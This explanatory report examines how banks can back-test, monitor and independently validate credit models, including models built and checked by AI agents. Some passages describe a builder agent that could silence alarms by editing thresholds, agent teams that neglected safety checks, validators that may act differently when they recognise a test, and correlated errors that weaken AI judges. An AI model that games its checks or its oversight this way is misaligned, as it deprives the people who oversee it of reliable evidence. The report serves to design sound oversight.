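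The hypothetical card lender opens 140,000 accounts a year, enough for 100 such tests if each model has its own segment of customers. If all 1,000 systems that the agent can build in a year were models with their own segments, each would get 140 accounts. A correct model would then have 2.8 defaults on average and a faulty one 4.2. With so few accounts, a 5% test needs at least seven defaults to flag a model, so it would catch the error only 13% of the time. The true default rate would have to be about 6.4%, more than three times the forecast, for the test to have an 80% chance of detecting the error.

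The lender could instead wait until each model has 1,400 accounts, and then another twelve months for the last of them to age.

| Models, each with its own segment | Accounts per model per year | Time to open 1,400 accounts | Time until all outcomes are known |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 140,000 | 4 days | About 1 year |
| 10 | 14,000 | 5 weeks | About 13 months |
| 100 | 1,400 | 1 year | 2 years |
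| 1,000 | 140 | 10 years | 11 years |

With 1,000 models, the lender would almost certainly replace each one long before it had tested it properly.

Even with a single model, the lender gains little by using it on everyone straight away. Four days of new accounts are enough for the test, and the rest of the wait is for borrowers to default. If the lender uses the faulty scorecard for all its customers in the meantime, it will open 140,000 accounts, and about 1,400 more of them will default than it forecast. If it limits the scorecard to 1,400 accounts, there will be about 14 extra defaults, and the result will arrive at nearly the same time. (It would be sensible to spread those accounts over a few weeks, in case one week is unusual.)

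Early signs such as a missed first payment can shorten the wait for outcomes, but they measure something slightly different from the outcome itself. Some people miss a first payment because they forgot to set up a transfer, and people who lose their job in month eight usually made the first payment on time.

### When models share customers

The table assumes each account belongs to one model, but several models can score the same account. A lender can also have a new model score every applicant in the background without using the scores. In principle, the lender could then test each of 1,000 models on all 140,000 accounts.

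If all 1,000 models are sound, a test with a 5% false-alarm rate will still flag about 50 of them. The simplest correction is to divide the 5% by the number of tests, which lowers each test's rate to 0.005%. By the same formula, each test then needs about 4,700 accounts instead of 1,400. Reaching that number is easy if the models share accounts, but impossible if each model has only 140.

Testing the same model repeatedly also raises the chance of a false alarm. Twelve independent monthly tests at the 5% significance level would give a sound model a 46% chance of at least one false alarm a year. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (Solozobov, 2026) describes statistical methods that stay valid however often someone checks the results, which suits automated monitoring. These methods generally need more data than a single test planned in advance.

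Finding the cause of a problem is also harder when several models act on the same account. If an account defaults after a scorecard, a limit formula and a fraud rule have all acted on it, the default alone does not show which of them was wrong. A recession can set off alarms for hundreds of models at once, including good ones. A model that runs in the background is still tested only on people the live systems approved.

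### Watching inputs for drift

Because back-tests are slow, banks also check whether their applicants have changed. The usual measure is the population stability index (PSI). The bank divides scores into bands and compares each band's expected share of people, e, with its actual share, a:

$$PSI = \sum_{\text{bands}} (a-e)\ln\frac{a}{e}$$

| Score band | Expected share | Actual share | Contribution |
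|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Below 540 | 20% | 30% | 0.041 |
| 540–559 | 30% | 30% | 0.000 |
| 560–579 | 30% | 25% | 0.009 |
| 580 and above | 20% | 15% | 0.014 |
| **Total** | **100%** | **100%** | **0.064** |

A common rule of thumb treats a PSI below 0.1 as no substantial change and one of 0.25 or more as a substantial change. Here the riskiest band has grown by half, but the PSI is only 0.064, so a lender that followed the rule would do nothing.

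The rule of thumb also ignores sample size, as du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues (2023) point out in *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures*. With ten equal bands and only 140 people, roughly one stable model in eight would exceed 0.1 by chance. Ordinary significance tests have the opposite weakness, because in large samples they detect changes that don't matter. In an example from the same paper, the share of men among 100,000 customers moves from 50% to 50.5%, and a standard test rejects the hypothesis that the population is stable. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) describes a study of live supply-chain models in which every such test was highly significant but none of the changes mattered in practice.

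A PSI can stay low while the inputs change, if one change raises scores and another lowers them. It can also rise when customers have not changed. Du Pisanie and colleagues give the example of a new lender that checks every potential customer's credit file for marketing purposes, which adds an enquiry to each file. The faulty three-accounts rule, which counts credit checks as opened accounts, would then refuse more people, although nobody had become riskier. Drift monitoring would detect a shift, but a person would have to find the cause.

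Faults present from the start don't show up as drift. If one of a scorecard's weights has had the wrong sign since launch, the scorecard's population stability index (PSI) can stay near zero for years, because the index only compares current applicants with those at launch.

Drift measures also miss changes in default rates among people whose recorded details are the same. Solozobov trained a simple fraud model on the first month of a public set of 590,540 online payments, then altered the data for later months. Adding random noise to three of the inputs set off the drift monitors in every month. In a separate test, Solozobov left the inputs unchanged but relabelled frauds as genuine payments until the recorded fraud rate fell to 0.2%. The monitors gave exactly the same readings as for unaltered data, which was guaranteed because they use only inputs and scores. A lender has much the same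 problem when rising unemployment makes people with the same incomes and debts more likely to default.

*Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026) simulated how long a model's decline can go undetected. The model's precision, the share of its alarms that were correct, fell from 0.78 to below 0.70, and no drift monitor gave a reliable warning. A detector that used real outcomes detected the decline soon after it began if outcomes arrived instantly, but not before the simulation ended if they took months or years.

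Combining several measures helps to some extent. Shoeibi, Shabanpour and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Decision-Support Audit Protocol for Supervision Drift in Proxy-Labeled Credit-Risk Prediction* that no single measure can separate a general rise in defaults from a change in what predicts them. They fixed their tests and thresholds before interpreting the results, which prevents an analyst from choosing a convenient threshold afterwards. When they tested their method by injecting artificial drift, it responded only to the larger shifts.

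### Watching decisions for harm

The lender can see a system's approvals, refusals and credit limits the same day they are issued and compare them with the forecasts in its inventory.

In the summer of 2025, the credit model of the online lending platform Upstart responded to signs of economic stress by approving fewer loans. The conversion rate fell from 23.9% to 20.6% in a quarter, and lending came to about $2.9 billion instead of the $3.3 billion that analysts expected, according to American Banker's *Upstart stock drops as AI model 'overreacts' to macro signals* (2025). The chief executive said that the model was "overreacting", but in its results announcement Upstart (2025) described the platform as "performing exactly as designed". Both can be true if the design is too sensitive. The tightening was visible in the number of approvals, but it is much harder to tell whether the extra refusals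 were mistakes, because the people refused had no loan to repay.

Differences between groups are similarly hard to interpret. A lower approval rate for one group may reflect discrimination or a real difference in credit risk. Default rates can mislead too. Suppose a lender approves everyone whose risk of default is below 10%. If most approved applicants in one group have a risk near 2% and most in another have a risk near 8%, the groups will default at different rates even though the lender held them to the same standard.

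*Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (Coots, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025) compares profits instead. If a lender prices risk correctly, loans to each group should earn about the same. The paper examines 79,251 three-year loans that a US platform made in 2019 without human involvement. Loans to women earned 9.1% a year and loans to men 8.3%. Loans to Black borrowers earned 7.7%, compared with 8.3% to 8.8% for White, Hispanic and Asian borrowers.

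The likely cause was a miscalibrated risk model that overestimated risk for women and underestimated it for Black borrowers, so women paid too much for their loans. The platform withheld its risk score, so Coots and colleagues had to train a substitute on the same inputs. They also relied on the platform's estimates of race and gender, inferred from names and other data. Adding race and gender to the model would correct the error, but they say it would violate US fair lending law.

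Establishing this took years of repayments on tens of thousands of loans; the lending decisions alone would not have been enough. Even so, the analysis of profits covers only people who received a loan. A lender whose customers are divided among 1,000 models could look for such a gap across its whole portfolio, but would struggle to do so within each model.

### Errors that leave no outcome

A bad approval eventually shows up as a default, but the lender has no repayment record for an applicant it wrongly refused. If the three-accounts rule turns away 7,000 good customers a year, the lender can back-test everyone it approved without detecting the error. The wrongful refusals at Wells Fargo were hard to spot for the same reason.

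A lender may never see outcomes for most of its applicants. *Hidden Tails* (2026) uses records from LendingClub, a US online lender, which rejected 337,277 of the 390,644 applications in the 2012 data. About 46% of the applications came from people with credit scores below 660. LendingClub made no loans in that range, so its records can't show how many of those people would have repaid.

A lender also can't safely judge the applicants it refused by the ones it accepted. *Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2024) uses unusual data from Monedo, a company that made small loans in Spain and had approved 1,967 applicants at random. Of the borrowers Monedo chose in the normal way, 39% fell at least three months behind, compared with 66% of those approved at random. Monedo usually accepted between 20% and 40% of applicants. At 30%, these numbers imply that about 78% of the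 people it refused would have fallen that far behind and 22% would have repaid.

Reject inference means estimating how refused applicants would have behaved and using the estimates to build or test a scorecard. The crudest version assumes that they would all have defaulted. At Monedo, this reduced the scorecard's AUC from 0.798 to 0.668. The best of the nine methods that Kozodoi and colleagues tried, which uses only refused applicants whose outcome seems fairly certain, raised it from 0.798 to 0.817. Five of the nine did worse overall than ignoring refused applicants.

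Reject inference was more useful for testing a scorecard than for building one. When Kozodoi and colleagues tested scorecards only on accepted applicants, the AUC estimates were typically off by 0.12, a very large error for this measure. They reduced the error to 0.01 by including refused applicants and repeatedly filling in their missing outcomes at random, based on a prior estimate of each person's risk. Using this method to decide how many people to accept raised estimated profits by about 8%.

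All these methods need an assumption about people with no repayment record. *Post-Rejection Follow-up Sampling* (2026) cites a 2004 study by Crook and Banasik, which found that the usual assumption held only under narrow conditions. The 2026 paper is about cryptocurrency trading, where a trader who passes up a trade can still watch the price. A lender can sometimes see how a refused applicant repaid another lender, but that loan had different terms. If a rule refuses everyone who has opened three accounts, the lender has no recent customers like them to learn from, and reject inference becomes a guess.

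### Approving a few people at random

A lender can find out more reliably whether refused applicants would repay by lending to some of them. Suppose it uses the three-accounts rule because it believes that the people it refuses would default 10% of the time, when the true rate is 5%. The earlier formula, adapted to detect a lower rate, gives a sample of about 185 accounts. If the lender approves that many applicants at random from those the rule would refuse, it has an 80% chance of discovering the mistake. If the true rate is 10%, the lender should expect to bear the losses from about 19 defaults.

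That is manageable for one rule, but for 1,000 rules the lender would need 185,000 such accounts, more than it opens in a year. It would need fewer if the same applicants failed several rules.

To estimate results for all applicants, the lender must give these test accounts extra weight. If it approves one in 20 of the applicants it would otherwise refuse, each one approved stands for 20 people. Payment companies have the same gap in their data, because they never learn whether a blocked payment was fraudulent. Manapat's *Counterfactual Evaluation of Machine Learning Models* discusses the problem at the payments company Stripe.

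The cost of random acceptance depends on which applicants the lender accepts. Monedo's random group contained about 530 more bad loans than the same number of normally chosen borrowers would have. *Adaptive Bounded Exploration and Intermediate Actions for Data Debiasing* (2025) proposes accepting only some of the applicants who fall between the cut-off and a second, lower limit. This saves money, but the lender learns nothing about anyone below the lower limit. In *JUBILEE* (2026), a simulation of debt collection, randomising up to 8% of decisions lowered the performance score by only about 0.5%. But a badly chosen collection call usually costs much less than a badly chosen loan, so a lender should expect random acceptance to cost more.

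Test loans can also harm borrowers. Someone who can't repay one ends up with a debt and a damaged credit record, which is a good reason to keep these loans small.

### When a model changes its own evidence

A model's decisions can also change the data later used to judge it. Suppose the agent's limit formula gives a new customer a limit of $500, and the customer runs up a balance of $450. Utilisation is 90%, which gives a score of 536 on the one-input scorecard, so the lender would refuse this person another card. The low limit makes the customer look risky, since the same balance on a $2,000 limit would mean utilisation of 22.5% and an approval.

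Refusals can have lasting effects too. In the lending simulation *Simulating Eutopia* (2026), borrowers who repay become wealthier, while refused applicants gain nothing. The lender's decisions in one round therefore affect who looks creditworthy in the next. *Adaptive Bounded Exploration and Intermediate Actions for Data Debiasing* uses a mathematical model to show that a lender that learns only from people above its cut-off can set the cut-off too high and keep it there.

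Acting on a model's predictions can make an accurate model look wrong. If staff call the customers with the highest predicted risk and help them catch up on payments, fewer of them will default than the model predicted. An agent that retrains on those results may conclude that these customers were low-risk, and staff will then stop calling them.

A lender can measure these effects by leaving a random group of customers under the old policy and comparing the two groups. The comparison also takes accounts and time. While the lender spends twelve months collecting outcomes for one scorecard, a builder agent can produce 1,000 more systems, some of them from data that the untested scorecard has already changed.

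### Can monitoring replace review before use?

Banks may have good reason to review less and monitor more. Validators had passed many of the models in which the ECB's inspectors later found severe problems, so passing a review doesn't guarantee that a model is sound. Monitoring measures how a system affects real customers, and software can monitor 1,000 systems almost as easily as ten. If a bank can switch off a faulty rule within an hour, a three-week review may cost more than the fault would.

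This is convincing for decisions that produce a measurable result quickly and that the bank can reverse. Lending decisions mostly fail on both counts.

| Decision | When the bank learns the result | Can it undo a mistake? | Could monitoring replace review? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing when to send a payment reminder | Within days | Mostly | **Yes** |
| Asking a cardholder to confirm a payment | Within minutes for most genuine payments, but months for missed fraud | Mostly | **Partly.** It works for needless queries but not for missed fraud |
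| Blocking a payment as fraud | Often never, unless the customer complains or the bank lets some through | Sometimes | **Only with random testing**, and only for small payments |
| Approving a credit card | After about a year | Partly, by cutting the limit | **No** |
| Refusing a credit card | Never, without random acceptance | Rarely, because the applicant has usually gone elsewhere | **No** |

Outcomes in fraud systems arrive 30 to 180 days after the decision, according to *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems*, even though these systems are often cited as an example of fast feedback. Monitoring also provides little evidence about rare events. For example, Silicon Valley Bank's assumption about deposits could have matched observed outcomes for years before a run.

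Current practice with AI agents does not suggest that automated monitoring is ready to replace human review. In *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025), 74% of the 31 teams that described how they evaluate their live agents relied on people to check the output, and 52% used a language model as a judge. Most of the agents studied had no fast automated signal of whether they were right. Coding agents were an exception because software tests give immediate results. A team with insurance agents, however, learned about errors through financial losses or delayed approvals for patients. A builder agent can check within seconds that its scorecard runs, but it must wait a year to learn whether the scorecard is any good.

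The methods are unsettled too. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) reports on workshops that the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation held in 2025, where participants were still asking how often to monitor. For defaults, the answer depends largely on the sample-size calculation, and daily back-testing is pointless for a model that gets 140 outcomes a year.

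Where monitoring can replace review, the bank still has to limit the damage an error can do before the first alarm. It might try a new reminder rule on 1% of customers and have software restore the old rule if complaints exceed a set level. For card approvals and refusals, the bank needs a review first, then a limited release in which it accepts some applicants at random, and a back-test once the outcomes are known.

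In either case, the builder agent should not be able to change the alarm thresholds or the definition of a default. Otherwise it could silence an alarm by changing the calculation, as JPMorgan and Silicon Valley Bank did with their risk limits.

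## What makes a validator independent

Keeping the builder agent away from its own alarm thresholds helps only if someone else does the checking. A lender with more models than reviewers will be tempted to give that job to a second agent. In SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve says the quality of a validation depends on the rigour of the review rather than on how the bank organises its departments. This does not rule out a validating agent, but the bank then has to decide what the agent should be independent of.

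### Four parts of independence

Independence has at least four parts, and a validator can have any of them without the others:

- incentives: the validator loses nothing by objecting
- information: the validator can learn about the model without relying on the builder's account
- method: the validator tests the model in a different way from the builder
- errors: the validator tends to miss different faults from the ones the builder misses

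Standing, the power to stop a model from going live, is a separate requirement.

A lender that wants a new scorecard validated could ask an employee who reports to the builder's manager, or a second agent that runs on the same base model as the builder agent.

| | Colleague under the same manager | Second agent on the same base model |
|---|---|---|
| Incentives | Poor. The manager who wants the launch also sets the colleague's bonus | Fair. An agent has no bonus, but whoever writes its instructions can push it towards a pass |
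| Information | Fair. The colleague can open the raw data but has heard the builder's explanations for months | Good in a fresh session with raw data, poor if it starts from the builder's cleaned table |
| Method | Fair. Teams share code and habits | Poor, unless the bank prescribes a different test |
| Errors | Fair. People with similar training still differ | Poor. Whatever misled the first agent will probably mislead the second |
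| Standing | Poor. To refuse is to overrule one's own manager | None, unless software blocks deployment without the agent's approval |

Banks deal with the main weakness of using a colleague as a validator by moving the colleague to another department, but moving an agent to another department does not address the mistakes it makes.

### Who assigns and pays the checker

Some of the clearest evidence on incentives comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, heavily polluting plants there have had to submit a yearly audit by an outside firm that the plant chose and paid. A firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could disqualify firms that filed inaccurate reports. But audits often sold for less than the cost of taking the measurements, so some auditors were probably not taking them.

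Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, ran a two-year experiment with all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions. Half of the plants carried on as before. For the other half, the researchers changed four things at once:

- Auditors were no longer the plant's choice, because a random draw assigned them.
- Auditors received a flat fee from a central fund.
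- A separate agency repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning.
- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on their accuracy.

Under the old system, 29% of audits falsely showed a reading within the legal limit, often only just within it. Under the new one, these false readings were 80% less likely. Auditors who worked under both systems at the same time reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement did not come from hiring more honest people. The plants also cut their emissions, and the dirtiest plants made the largest cuts.

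The four changes were made together, so the experiment can't separate their effects. Pollution is also easier to recheck than a validator's judgement, since a second agency can repeat the reading a week later. Still, a bank could copy most of the design. Someone outside the business unit would assign the validator, and someone else would redo a random share of validations without warning.

An agent validator doesn't need a fee, but somebody at the bank still chooses it, writes its instructions and decides whether to run it again after a bad report. A team that can rerun a validation until it passes has much the same power as a plant that can change auditors. If each run has an independent 10% chance of missing a fault, there is a 41% chance that at least one of five runs will pass the faulty system. The bank therefore has to log every run and keep the first result.

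A whole bank can benefit when its models underestimate risk. Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2022) used German loan data to study rules that tied capital requirements to banks' internal models. They found that banks systematically underreported risk, and that banks with more to gain underreported it more.

Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng (2017) studied how banks report trading risk. A bank's losses should exceed its 99% VaR on only two or three trading days a year, so frequent breaches suggest that the estimate is too low. Breaches became more common in the quarter after a bank's equity fell. Underreporting was also especially frequent when the financial system was under stress, which is when supervisors most need accurate figures.

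Neither result shows who inside the bank lowered the numbers. But developers and validators both work for the institution that benefits from holding less capital, so putting them in separate departments can't completely remove the incentive to lower the numbers. An agent could get the same incentive from its instructions, or people could introduce it by keeping only the agent's most convenient results.

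### The chance that both validators miss a fault

Adding a second validator is worth little if it overlooks the same faults as the first. Suppose the first misses a share p₁ of all faults, the second misses a share p₂, and ρ is the correlation between their misses. Then

$$P(\text{both miss}) = p_1p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

The first term is the overlap that would occur by chance. The second is the extra overlap because the same faults are hard for both. If each validator misses 10% of faults, the results are:

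| Correlation ρ | Faults that both miss | Share of the first validator's misses that the second catches |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 1% | 90% |
| 0.25 | 3.25% | 67.5% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 45% |
| 1 | 10% | 0% |

If the two validators' misses have a correlation of 0.5, more than five times as many faults get through as a bank would expect if it assumed independence. A person who missed 55% of faults, but independently of the first validator, would be as useful as the second agent, which misses 10%. A mediocre reviewer who tends to miss different faults can therefore be worth keeping.

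A validator's accuracy matters as well as its independence. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) applies the same formula to two language models that both accept a false claim, and points out that a more diverse checker may also be less accurate. Replacing an agent that misses 10% of faults at a correlation of 0.5 with one that misses 40% at a correlation of 0.2 would raise the joint miss rate from 5.5% to 6.9%.

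### How alike are language models' mistakes?

Software engineers faced this problem long before language models. In N-version programming, several people write a program from the same specification, the versions run side by side, and the system uses the majority answer. The method assumes that separately written programs fail independently. Knight and Leveson tested this assumption in their 1986 paper, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*.

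Knight and Leveson had students at two universities write 27 programs that used radar data to decide whether to launch an interceptor against an incoming object. They told the students not to discuss the work, then ran every program on a million test cases. Six programs never failed, and 23 of the 27 were right more than 99.9% of the time. But they failed together far more often than independent programs would have, and on some inputs eight failed at once. Knight and Leveson had suspected that some parts of a problem are harder for everyone, and the students gave similar answers when asked which parts were difficult.

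Some supporters of N-version programming disputed the experiment, and Knight and Leveson accused them of describing it inaccurately in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. For years, the cost of writing several versions of a program confined the method mostly to safety-critical systems. Language models have made extra versions cheap, and people are trying the method again, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026).

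Language models make many of the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues studied more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked wrong answers at random. Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

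That last result could cancel much of the benefit of better models. Suppose two validators improve from missing 10% of faults to missing 5%, while the correlation between their misses rises from 0.3 to 0.6. The share of faults that both miss falls only from 3.7% to 3.1%.

Shared mistakes also affect how models grade each other. Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to mark the others, and found that this gave too much credit to models less accurate than the judge, especially those from the same company. Shared mistakes can explain most of this without any favouritism, since a judge that gets a question wrong will mark the same wrong answer correct when another model gives it. But models may also favour text that resembles their own. Gorbett and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Panickssery and colleagues that found such a bias towards a model's own output. A bank could reduce that bias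 by having another program rewrite the builder's report in a neutral style, but this would not remove a mistake that the builder and the validator share.

Adding more judges helps surprisingly little. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven companies to say whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.391. A standard formula converts this into the number of independent votes that would carry the same information:

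$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)\bar\rho} = \frac{9}{1+8\times 0.391} \approx 2.2$$

Here k is the number of judges and ρ̄ is their average correlation. Even an unlimited number of judges with this correlation would be worth only 2.6 independent votes. The nine-model panel was right 72.0% of the time, and its best member was right 71.8% of the time. A panel of independent judges of the same quality would have been right about 94% of the time. When all nine models agreed, they were wrong in 9.1% of cases. Asking them to reason step by step made their errors more alike.

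The evidence that using models from different companies makes a validator more independent is weak. In Kohli's panel, each of the three most similar pairs combined models from different companies. Gorbett and colleagues compared 15 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Under one way of reading the models' internal activity, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation of their errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. Under a second way, that share rose slightly.

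All these experiments used short questions with fixed answers, and none tested the validation of a credit model. A validating agent can also run code, so if it recomputes a scorecard's weights from raw data, it will probably notice a reversed sign even if the builder agent missed it. Correlated errors are more worrying for questions that code can't settle, such as whether a lender would have known a field's value on the day of the application.

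### Discover's two crews

In *Agentic AI Systems Applied to Tasks in Financial Services*, Okpala, Golgoon and Kannan (2025) built one crew of agents to develop a model and another to validate it, an arrangement that a bank short of validators might consider. All three researchers worked at Discover Financial Services, a US card company, but they used public data.

The modelling crew had eight agents. Six split the data, explored it, prepared the inputs, chose a type of model, trained the model and evaluated it. One wrote the documentation, and a "judge" reviewed the others' work. The validating crew had six agents. One compared the documentation with a modelling guide, one retrained the model, one examined which inputs mattered most, and one tested the model on altered data. The other two were a writer and a judge. A human expert gave the agents their tasks, read their output and typed in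 corrections.

The crews worked on three datasets. The validating crew altered the test data by assigning new values to numerical inputs and adding extreme values.

| Data | Accuracy | Precision | Precision with new values | Precision with extreme values |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Card fraud, 284,807 payments | 99.9% | 97.6% | 54.1% | 91% |
| Card approval | 99.9% | About 100% | 99.8% | Little changed |
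| Loan default, 32,581 loans | 93.4% | 97.2% | 52.2% | 96% |

The models performed about as well as ones from an automated model-building program. Retraining the loan model gave 93.36% accuracy, compared with 93.42% originally. But the agent that retrained it used settings from the modelling crew, so this checked the calculation, not the design. The test with new values is also hard to interpret. Randomly assigned inputs no longer describe a real borrower, and a model that relies mostly on categories such as job title will pass because the test doesn't change those.

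The card-approval model's near-perfect results should have made a validator suspicious. Its most important inputs included whether an applicant owned a work or mobile phone, family size and housing type. These inputs give little reason to expect almost no errors, so a validator would normally check for data leakage or a problem with how the researchers defined default. Okpala and colleagues instead took the model's stability as a sign that it had captured the patterns in the data well.

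For the loan model, the agent responsible for conceptual soundness approved of the most important inputs because they fitted what people know about lending. These inputs included the loan's grade and interest rate, which normally reflect a lender's earlier judgement of the borrower's risk. Using them is acceptable in a model of existing loans, but in a model for new applications the lender could be predicting default from its own previous decision. The agent's published answer does not discuss this difference.

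The human expert did catch some errors. The retraining agent's code crashed until the expert told it how to load a file, and the agent testing altered data failed to run the model on it. But at least one error stayed in the published log. The code calculated an AUC of 0.766 for the loan model on the new values, but the agent's final report gives 0.823, which the code had printed for the extreme values. The agent or someone preparing the log for publication could have introduced this error.

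The paper also contains a human error. It describes 78% of the loans as defaults, but its accuracy, precision and recall figures imply that about 22% were.

The second crew was not very independent of the first, judged by the four parts of independence. The human expert oversaw both crews. The validators worked from the builders' documentation, settings and saved model, and both crews used the same base models, GPT-3.5 Turbo and DeepSeek-R1, for most of their work. Okpala and colleagues call the second judge "a replica" of the first, with added expertise in model risk. These models are now well out of date, and a current agent would make fewer coding errors, but newer models alone would not make the crews more independent.

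The researchers do not report planting faults to test whether the validating crew would find them. They checked the outputs themselves and found them consistent, so the experiment is good evidence that agents can carry out the steps of a validation. It does not measure how often the validating crew misses faults, which a bank would need to know before relying on that crew.

### Why reviewers need standing

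Dividing a validation among several agents also creates the risk that each does its own part and none assesses whether the model should go live. Psychologists call this diffusion of responsibility. People in a group are less likely to act when they can assume someone else will.

*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) found similar behaviour in AI agents. In one task, agents built a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis. They were supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and spend no more than $1,000 per patient on average. It was impossible to do both, so they had to choose between safety and cost. The researchers compared single agents with teams of one manager and eight programmers, all on the same base model.

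With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five Anthropic models, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the team's program than for the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and small for the other two. Team members tested the whole program less often than the single agent did, and were less likely to fix it when they found it was missing patients. Those differences statistically accounted for 84% of the gap.

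Peer review did not reliably help, even when the researchers told reviewers to look for safety problems. Naming one agent as safety lead, with permission to change any file, worked better, and did so most reliably when the manager also wrote a safety specification. In a second task, a news recommender, the gaps were smaller and less strongly linked to diffusion of responsibility. The study covers only Anthropic's models, and its safety score measures how cautiously agents balanced two goals, not whether they noticed a hidden fault.

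It is still useful evidence that a reviewer needs authority as well as an instruction to look for problems. But a bank should not copy the safety lead exactly, because a validator that rewrites a scorecard becomes one of its builders, and someone else then has to review the changes. A validator should instead have the authority to block a model and send it back with reasons.

### Don't human validators share blind spots too?

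People who build and validate credit models often took the same courses, read the same textbooks and worked at the same few banks. In Knight and Leveson's experiment, people wrote the programs that failed on the same inputs. Human validators also approved many of the models in which the ECB later found serious problems. If correlated errors disqualify AI validators, it seems only fair that they disqualify human ones too.

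The available comparisons suggest that people's errors are less alike than models' errors, but both comparisons have flaws. Kohli estimated that ten human answers were worth between 4.0 and 5.8 independent votes, compared with 2.2 to 2.5 for the nine models. However, the study counted the answer most people gave as correct, so a mistake most people made was not counted as an error. This makes the human panel look more independent than it was.

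*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports that three models' forecast errors on 568 questions had an average correlation of 0.77, while human forecasters are typically between 0.1 and 0.3. The human range comes from earlier research, not from the same questions. Part of the models' correlation also doesn't reflect shared blind spots, because any sensible forecasters will be wrong in the same direction when something unlikely happens.

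The objection is right that a person is not automatically independent, but two people are never as similar as two sessions with one base model, so a second copy of the builder is not necessarily as good a validator as a person. A bank can also use both human and AI validators. To judge how well that works, it would need to know how often a person and an agent both miss the same fault, which none of these studies measured.

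Bank quants, the specialists who build and check financial models, have disagreed for years about whether AI can validate banks' models. *Bot's job?*, an article in the trade publication Risk.net that seems to date from late 2022, reported that some quants doubted it could, while supervisors cautiously welcomed the idea. A later article on Risk.net's *Model validation* page describes validation as a bottleneck for European banks and AI assistants as a credible response, with some already in production. The same page reports that one quant wants banks to treat AI models as would-be hackers, and that regulators question whether keeping a human in the loop is an effective control.

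Some model-risk managers also want to take part while a model is in development, according to the same page. They would learn about problems earlier, when those are easier to fix. But a validator who helped choose the model's inputs would later be reviewing their own advice. A bank could get both early involvement and an independent review by having one person advise the builders and another validate the result.

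### Designing an independent check

A bank can improve a validating agent's incentives and information without any new technology. Someone outside the business unit should start the agent and write its instructions. The agent should have read-only access to the raw records, but it should not see the launch date or the builder's opinion of the model. If it reads the builder's report first, it may find the report convincing, so before it sees the scorecard it should write down whether each input should raise or lower the score and when the lender would have learned that input's value. The bank can then compare that list with the finished design.

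To vary the validation method, the bank should use ordinary software for the checks it can settle, such as arithmetic, the borders between bins and whether the live file matches the approved one. It could then ask the validating agent to look for ways the scorecard fails rather than assess it overall, for example by finding applicants whom it would treat absurdly. A different base model is worth using if it is about as accurate as the first, but the evidence so far suggests only a modest gain.

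If the bank uses several validating agents, it should investigate every serious objection rather than decide by majority vote. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on legal questions. Their majority vote was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, but at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. Investigating objections preserves correct minority opinions that a vote would discard, but it also produces more false alarms.

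Gorbett and colleagues offer a way to find some shared errors with little effort and without knowing the right answers. The bank asks each validator about a statement and its opposite in separate sessions, such as "the lender knew this value when the customer applied" and "the lender did not know this value when the customer applied". One of the two must be false, so two validators that accept both share an error. In three of the study's datasets, 8% to 37% of what two models jointly accepted was false, and such contradictions were enough to prove an error rate of 2% to 11%. The method can't detect a shared error when both validators accept a false statement and reject its opposite.

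To find out how many faults its validators miss, the bank has to add known faults to copies of sound models and send the copies through the normal validation process. Good choices include faults that have already caused trouble, such as a reversed weight, credit checks counted as opened accounts, or an input that the lender learns only after a default. The test should also include sound models, because otherwise a validator that rejects everything would get a perfect score.

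Suppose the bank sends 100 planted faults to both an agent and a person. The agent misses 10, the person misses 20, and both miss the same 6. If their misses were independent, they would share about 2. The correlation is therefore

$$\rho = \frac{0.06 - 0.10\times 0.20}{\sqrt{0.10\times 0.90\times 0.20\times 0.80}} = \frac{0.04}{0.12} \approx 0.33$$

and the bank has an estimate, for its own models and validators, of the number that the published studies do not provide. It needs a fair number of faults for this. An agent that misses 6 of 60 has a measured miss rate of 10%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 5% to 20%. Finding all 30 faults in a smaller test would still be compatible with a true miss rate of nearly 10%.

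Planted faults measure only how well validators find the kinds of fault that somebody thought to plant. If the bank asks the same base model to invent them, it will get faults that the model can imagine and may therefore spot easily. Faults from real incidents and from people outside the team are better. An agent may also recognise an artificial test and look harder than usual, so the planted copies should resemble ordinary submissions. The bank has to keep these copies out of live use, which is simplest if the deployment software already holds a list of their fingerprints.

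A named person should have the power to refuse a model. The deployment software should enforce a refusal, and neither the builder's manager nor the agent should be able to override it. This person needs the raw evidence as well as the agent's summary, and enough time to read it. JPMorgan's reviewers approved its VaR model despite a weakness they had noticed, so formal authority is not enough. The bank can test the approver by occasionally submitting a deliberately flawed model, which it will not deploy to customers, with a validation report that wrongly passes it. If the approver signs off, the human check has failed.

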